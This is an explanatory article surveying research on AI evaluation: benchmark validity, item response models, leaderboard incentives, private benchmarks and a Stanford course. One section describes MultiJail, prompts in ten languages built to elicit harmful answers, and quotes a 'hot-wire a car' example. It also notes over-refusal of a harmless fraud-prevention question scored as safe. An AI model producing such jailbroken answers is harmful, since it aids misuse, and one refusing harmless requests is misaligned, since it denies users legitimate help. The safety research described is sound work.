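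Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format (such as multiple choice, or free answers graded by an AI judge) predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Some of the agreement between refusal benchmarks may therefore reflect how well models produce answers that an AI judge scores highly.

Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The usual BBQ accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

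The fairness test from *DecodingTrust*, which Truong co-wrote, had a similar problem. It asks models to use details such as education, race and gender to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and gives a worse score when predictions differ more between groups. Scores were more closely related to models' knowledge than to their bias, and models with more knowledge tended to score worse. A model that knows more about real income inequality may make less equal predictions and so appear less fair.

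### Safety across languages

The same question sometimes measures different things for different groups, a familiar problem in translated exams. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in safety tests in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* Truong is third of the four authors and shares senior authorship with Koyejo. The team used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages designed to elicit harmful answers. They gave each prompt ten times to 61 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million responses.

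The usual measure is the share of prompts that succeed in getting a harmful answer. It cannot distinguish an unsafe model from a difficult language or a bad translation, so Zhang and colleagues extended IRT to separate them:

P(safe response) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general safety and δ is its adjustment for the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. α is the prompt's discrimination. To distinguish γ from τ, they chose the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and held τ close to zero for them.

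Earlier studies had found that guardrails are weakest in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese, but Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of the 61 configurations were less safe in English. xAI's Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Only 2.2% of the Grok responses they checked misunderstood the prompt, so misunderstanding does not explain the difference. The 22 configurations are weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the 61 come from only 16 models run at different randomness settings, and Grok accounts for 16 of the 22. On a second dataset, 22 of 53 configurations were less safe in English, and these included more GPT configurations and fewer Grok ones.

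Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations caused some of the extreme cases. In one, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car". Native speakers also examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as references to the FBI. Some prompts were questionable in any language. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. MultiJail counts refusing this request as safe behavior.

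Zhang and colleagues also found that a single ability explained most of the variation in safety on MultiJail. MultiJail tests only whether models refuse harmful requests, not bias, privacy or over-refusal, so this finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the weak agreement between safety benchmarks in Desai's study. On the second dataset, the evidence for a single ability barely passed the researchers' threshold.

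### What drives leaderboard rankings

In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and seven colleagues, including Truong as fifth author, studied more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures for the models' abilities and chose one with a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark. General ability rose strongly with model size. Some questions were still more closely related than the chosen structure could explain, a sign that something other than the intended abilities affects the scores.

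They also divided the variation in scores among its possible sources. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 43%, mainly because some are harder than others. The contributor who submitted the model accounted for about 9%, compared with 4% for the model's architecture and 2% for the type of tuning or deployment. The contributor effect probably reflects factors the leaderboard does not record, such as training data and tuning methods.

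Hardy and colleagues found that model size affects general ability more consistently than it affects raw scores, which supports the decision in Truong's scaling paper to forecast ability instead of scores. On a scale where 1 means that size has the same effect in every group of models and 0.5 means that the variation is as large as the average effect, consistency was 0.97 for general ability and 0.53 for raw scores. The two figures come from different statistical models, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide.

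Ranking the models by general ability gave an order broadly similar to the leaderboard's (correlation 0.86), but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% by general ability. Hardy and colleagues attribute such changes to noise in the leaderboard. Part of the change must have a simpler cause, since a ranking by general ability leaves out a model's unusual strength on any one benchmark.

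Hardy and colleagues also suggest that tuning a model to follow instructions weakens its "soft reasoning" on MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning problems. The evidence is mixed. Using a chat template, which goes with instruction tuning, raised the ability specific to instruction following by 1.82 and lowered the one specific to MuSR by 1.03, but the second effect was much less consistent (0.47, against 0.99 for the first). The paper also describes a small negative effect of model size on MuSR ability, but its table of estimates shows a small positive one.

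### Publishing the answers to each question

All these studies need each model's answer to each question, which developers and leaderboards often do not publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a position paper by Han Jiang, Truong (fifth author) and seven others, argues that publishing these answers in a common format should be normal practice. To show this is feasible, Jiang and colleagues built OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

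Their examples show problems that an average score can hide. On one of three MMLU questions they examined in detail, stronger models did better, as they should, but on the other two, some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse. Jiang and colleagues also examined about 1,000 simple logic puzzles from the bAbI benchmark. In a typical puzzle, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must say what Emily is afraid of. When they grouped the puzzles by which models solved them, the groups largely matched the animal in the answer, with "wolf" puzzles in one group and "sheep" puzzles in another. The scores therefore reflected both which animals a model tended to name and its ability to reason.

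The main drawback is contamination. Once questions and answers are public, they can end up in training data, and a later model may score well by memorizing them. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers can filter out known questions, and that published answers help outsiders investigate suspected contamination. Filtering depends on the developers' cooperation, though. Jiang and colleagues also suggest keeping some questions secret or delaying publication. A delay would protect the questions for a while, but outsiders could not check the scores while people were using them to choose between models.

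The answers already exist, so nobody has to run the models again, but someone still has to convert, check and store them. Jiang and colleagues offer conversion tools but admit that maintaining a shared collection would take sustained effort from many groups. Koyejo describes benchmark developers as wanting reliable tests but hesitating to maintain them, which suggests that this effort may be hard to secure.

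## Incentives, private benchmarks and the case for a measurement science

Publishing a benchmark's questions and answers helps outsiders find faults, but it also lets AI developers see what to train for. This can distort development even if no test question leaks into the training data. A company that knows a benchmark covers only coding in English has a reason to concentrate on that and neglect other abilities people need. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper Truong and Wang wrote with Truong's advisers, Haber and Koyejo, for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, uses game theory to work out how an evaluator could change this incentive.

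### Hidden tests chosen at random

In their game, an evaluator announces how the test will work, a developer builds a model, and the evaluator then runs the test. A task can be anything from a single prompt to a whole benchmark. The evaluator wants the model to do well on every task that matters to society but knows of only some of them. The developer may know of others, for example from its own private safety tests.

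If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for that list. Truong and colleagues prove that society can then end up with a worse model than the developer could have built. Their proof adds an important task that isn't on the list and that a different model would do best. It does not show that every published test fails in this way, and training for one task often helps with others.

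They propose keeping the list of tasks secret and scoring the model on one drawn at random. A developer that wants the highest expected score will then prepare for every task it thinks might come up, which may include tasks the evaluator has never heard of.

Suppose people need coding and medical advice equally. A model's skill at each task is scored from 0 to 1, and the limited training budget means the squares of the two scores can add up to at most 1. A developer that knows the test covers only coding will choose a coding score of 1 and a medical score of 0, for an average of 0.5. If it thinks the test is equally likely to cover either task, it will choose 0.71 for each, which gives the best possible average. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the test covers coding and a 20% chance that it covers medical advice, it will choose 0.97 for coding and 0.24 for medical advice, for an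 average of 0.61.

The benefit therefore depends on what the developer believes. A developer that correctly guesses which tasks the evaluator knows about will train for those alone, even if the list is secret. Truong and colleagues express this as a limit on the loss, meaning how far the model falls short of the best one the developer could have built:

loss ≤ 4B · TV(μ, π̃)

- μ is the importance of each task to society, as a share of the total.
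- π̃ is the probability the developer gives to each task coming up.
- TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between μ and π̃ over all tasks, ignoring their signs. It is 0 when the two match exactly and 1 when they have no task in common.
- B is the largest difference in score that any two models could have on any one task.

The loss is a weighted average of score differences, so it can never exceed B. This makes the limit uninformative once TV reaches a quarter. In the example with an 80% chance of coding, B is 1 and TV is 0.3, so the limit is 1.2, but the actual loss is 0.10. Comparing the best model with the chosen one task by task would reduce the constant in the proof from 4 to 2, but the limit in this example would still be 0.6.

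### Leaks over repeated tests

A score based on one random task is too noisy for a leaderboard. Averaging over k tasks divides the variance by roughly k, but it also shows the developer more of what the evaluator tests. If the developer has observed m tasks in total, and |F| is the number of tasks that exist, the limit becomes

loss ≤ 4B · m/(m + |F|)

This exceeds B, and so says nothing, once m passes a third of |F|. With 100 tasks and 5 shown per round, that happens in the seventh round. The smaller constant would keep the limit informative until the twentieth:

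| Round | Tasks observed (m) | Limit with constant 4 | Limit with constant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.19B | 0.10B |
| 6 | 30 | 0.92B | 0.46B |
| 7 | 35 | 1.04B | 0.52B |
| 20 | 100 | 2.00B | 1.00B |

When the limit is uninformative, the theorem no longer rules out a large loss, but the loss may still be small. The theorem also relies on the strong assumption that the developer starts out believing the test matches society's needs exactly. The proof gives this belief as much weight as |F| observed tasks. The theorem as stated gives it the weight of only one, which is probably a slip, because the limit would then be uninformative after a single observed task.

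If the evaluator only replaces old questions with new ones of the same kind, the developer still learns which kinds of task to expect. The evaluator therefore has to shift the test towards neglected abilities. In Truong and colleagues' model, the evaluator finds a gap in each round, with larger gaps more likely to be found, and moves a fixed share of the test's weight to tasks near it. They suggest finding gaps through audits and reports of failures, and show that user complaints could reveal gaps in this way if people complain more about worse failures. However, people can only complain about failures they notice, and convincing but wrong medical advice may draw few complaints.

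Correction does not guarantee that the loss falls to zero. Each correction covers only part of what is missing, which leaves an error term in the formula of about 0.4 in one of the paper's examples. That term disappears only if every correction spreads the weight over all tasks according to their importance, which the evaluator could not do without already knowing what society needs.

### The MMLU-Pro simulation

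To illustrate the theory, Truong and colleagues used real answers from 48 models to 13,542 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They estimated eight underlying skills from these answers, along with how much each question depends on each skill. They then simulated the developer, the evaluator and the rounds of testing, representing each simulated model as a way of dividing a fixed budget among the eight skills. The simulation used 400 tasks, but the evaluator knew of only 90, and four of the eight skills weren't needed for any of those 90.

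In a single round, the secret random test produced a nearly ideal model if the developer knew of tasks covering all eight skills and had enough of them to train on. Publishing the tasks gave worse results, no matter how many the evaluator published. Over repeated rounds without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. When the evaluator did correct, the loss rose at first and then fell. The total loss over 200 rounds ranged from under 0.1 to nearly 8 across all settings, and was highest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected slowly.

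The simulated developer behaves as the theory assumes, so these results cannot show how real companies would react. They can still be used to check the paper's formula for how many tasks to reveal per round. If the evaluator corrects 1% of the test per round, the formula gives about 10 tasks, but the best number in the simulation was 3. If the evaluator corrects 10%, the formula gives about 12, but the best number was 34. A wide range of numbers did almost equally well at the faster rate, so the error there matters little, but the formula greatly underestimates how many more tasks an evaluator can reveal when correction is faster.

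Correcting a real benchmark this quickly may be difficult. HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while other researchers were producing hundreds a year.

### Private questions, public design

Outsiders cannot check a secret test, so they have to trust whoever runs it. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a compromise in which the evaluator keeps a benchmark's content secret, including its questions and answer key, but publishes its design, meaning what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does.

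They take the SAT, the American college admissions test, as their model. The College Board keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US standards agency NIST similarly tests face recognition software on secret images and publishes its methods and results. As a government body, it has no commercial interest in which software performs best.

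Scale AI is in a more awkward position because it ranks language models on private tests and also sells training data to AI developers. If that data resembles the tests, its customers will have an advantage that outsiders cannot easily detect. Openness has not prevented unfairness either. Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers, publishes its rules and much of its data, yet Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest result.

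Test questions are also harder to keep secret when testing AI models than when testing students. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, an evaluator has to send the company every question, and the company can keep them. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing questions regularly and limiting how often any model is tested on them.

They don't draw a clear line for scoring. They count the rules for marking answers and calculating a total score as content, which should be secret, but elsewhere list scoring methods among the things to publish. This matters because researchers needed the questions and the models' answers to find GSM8K's grading faults. If a private benchmark had similar faults, its owner would have to find them. Truong also co-wrote the proposal to publish models' answers to individual questions, which treats secrecy as the exception.

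Publishing a test's design also conflicts with *Strategic Evaluation*, where the evaluator benefits if developers overestimate how much the test covers. Developers could see from a public design which abilities the test leaves out. An evaluator might have to describe the design too broadly for them to work this out, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the test is any good.

### Competition between developers

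*Strategic Evaluation* considers a single developer who wants a high score, but real developers also want to beat each other. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies several developers who compete for places on a leaderboard. Each developer's model has a certain underlying quality, and the developer can pay for extra training aimed at the benchmark.

A developer will pay for this training if overtaking the next model costs less than the higher place is worth. Chen and colleagues prove that when this is true anywhere on the leaderboard, no stable outcome (Nash equilibrium) exists, because at least one developer would always gain by changing its plan. They conclude that current benchmarks generally create this situation. It is most likely when scores are close enough that a little training changes the order.

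They propose that the evaluator train every model on the same benchmark-specific data before testing it. Extra training brings smaller and smaller gains, so after this shared training a developer would have to spend much more to overtake a rival. With enough shared training, no developer gains from training for the benchmark, and the models rank by underlying quality.

Chen and colleagues estimated the effect using Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. With no common preparation, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 steps of preparation for every model, changing the ranking would take 384,668 extra steps. They calculated the larger number from fitted curves instead of running the training, so its exact size means little. They also used a single family of models and treated size as a measure of quality.

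The two proposals address different problems. Common preparation makes rankings on an existing benchmark fairer, but it gives developers no reason to work on abilities the benchmark omits. It also requires the evaluator to train every model, which is difficult if a company will not share its weights or offer fine-tuning. A secret random test encourages broader training, but only among developers who want a high average score. If only first place counts, a developer that is behind might do better by specializing and hoping the test happens to cover its specialty. Truong and colleagues do not model this case.

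### Evaluation as inference

Truong's general position is clearest in the textbook *AI Measurement Science*, where he and Koyejo treat evaluation as inference about unobserved properties. The evaluator therefore has to state what the property is, how it produces the system's answers and how uncertain the estimate is.

Truong and Koyejo also argue that answers alone cannot establish validity, because different explanations can predict the same answers. If models that do well on medical questions also do well on legal ones, the cause could be a shared reasoning ability or direct connections between the questions, such as facts that help with both. The two researchers therefore want evaluators to gather several kinds of evidence, including evidence on whether the questions cover the subject, whether scores agree with other measures and carry over to new settings, and what happens when people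 act on the scores.

Statistics can't settle every choice in evaluation. Truong and Koyejo write in the textbook's conclusion, on the AIMS Lab website, that technical choices in evaluation "are never value-neutral", since the choice of questions defines what the test measures. Setting μ in *Strategic Evaluation* also requires a value judgment, because somebody has to decide which tasks matter to society. Truong and Koyejo see the main obstacle to better evaluation as cultural, because AI researchers have put speed ahead of rigor.

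### A roadmap based on prediction

In *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (2026), Truong, Goodman and colleagues propose judging evaluation methods by how well they predict. They set out two challenges, which apply to both students and AI models.

One problem is predicting answers when ability is fixed. Truong and colleagues consider the simplest version, filling gaps in a partly complete response matrix, largely solved. Predicting the difficulty of a question nobody has answered works in some areas. For reading comprehension questions in American schools, predicted and measured difficulty correlated at 0.77. Predicting how a new student or model would answer is harder. Language models imitating students produced realistic results on a simple reading test, but when they imitated programming students, the estimated abilities correlated with the real ones at only about 0.36, partly because models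 trained mostly on correct code are bad at making beginners' mistakes.

The other challenge is to track an ability as it changes. If an AI tutor gives a student easier questions, the student's scores will rise even if they have learned nothing. AI evaluation has a similar problem when a model has already seen the test questions in training. Truong and colleagues want researchers to register forecasts of future models' performance and later compare them with the results, as weather forecasters do. They hope a public contest could do for evaluation what the ImageNet competition did for image recognition.

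The figures in their main example of why this is urgent are inconsistent. They report that removing about 8.8% of GSM8K's questions as faulty raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 80.9% to 94.6%, and its rank from ninth to second among 11 models. But even if the model had got every removed question wrong, removing them would have raised its score only to 88.7%, which would put it seventh. Perhaps some answers were also regraded. The roadmap also repeats the misdated safety trend for GPT-3.5.

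That trend is an odd example, because Truong and colleagues exclude safety evaluation from the roadmap, arguing that the right answer depends on context and values. They also assume that developers don't game the test, though such gaming is the central problem in *Strategic Evaluation*.

### The Stanford course and competition

The textbook accompanies a course that Stanford University's *CS 321M* (2026) page describes as a response to a "measurement crisis". The seven teaching staff listed for spring 2026 include Truong's co-authors Mike Hardy and Anka Reuel but not Truong, whose clearest contribution to the course is the textbook.

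In one assignment, students assess six real claims about AI benchmarks, predict how their classmates will judge them, and then debate them. Another is the Predictive Evaluation Competition, which puts part of the roadmap into practice. From April 22 to June 5, teams of up to three students built programs to predict how models would answer questions for which no answers were available. Teams could also let their programs choose some answers to look up first. The organizers scored the programs on a private test set, following the idea of a public design and secret content. The predictions and a four-page report together counted for a quarter of the course grade.

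### Problems the textbook leaves open

The textbook's methods suit questions with right and wrong answers, but much of what people ask of AI models, such as writing or long conversations, has no single correct answer. Evaluators often use another AI model as the judge, and its biases can be hard to detect. For example, a consistency check alone would miss the bias of a judge that always favors the first of two answers. In a student project from the course, Emma Beharry tested a new benchmark of four kinds of deception and found that the scores depended more on which AI judge gave them than on the kind of deception.

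Truong and Koyejo ask how evaluation can remain valid once AI models outperform the people checking their work. AI could help the checkers, but researchers know little about how accurate or biased the results are. The textbook also lists problems that appear in Truong's own studies, including how many separate abilities a test should measure, how to keep difficulty estimates up to date, and whether a test is equally fair to different kinds of model. Researchers still disagree even about basic terms, such as what "reasoning" means for an AI model.

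AI agents may be the hardest case, because it is unclear what counts as one question or one answer when an agent spends hours using tools and correcting its own mistakes. The roadmap suggests treating the whole task as a single question if it has a clear measure of success, but this ignores everything the agent did along the way. Another student, Vasundhara Srinivasan, examined three agent benchmarks and found that overall differences between agents explained less than 3% of the variation in results. How well particular agents suited particular tasks explained 7% to 23%, so an agent's place on a leaderboard may depend largely on which tasks the benchmark includes.
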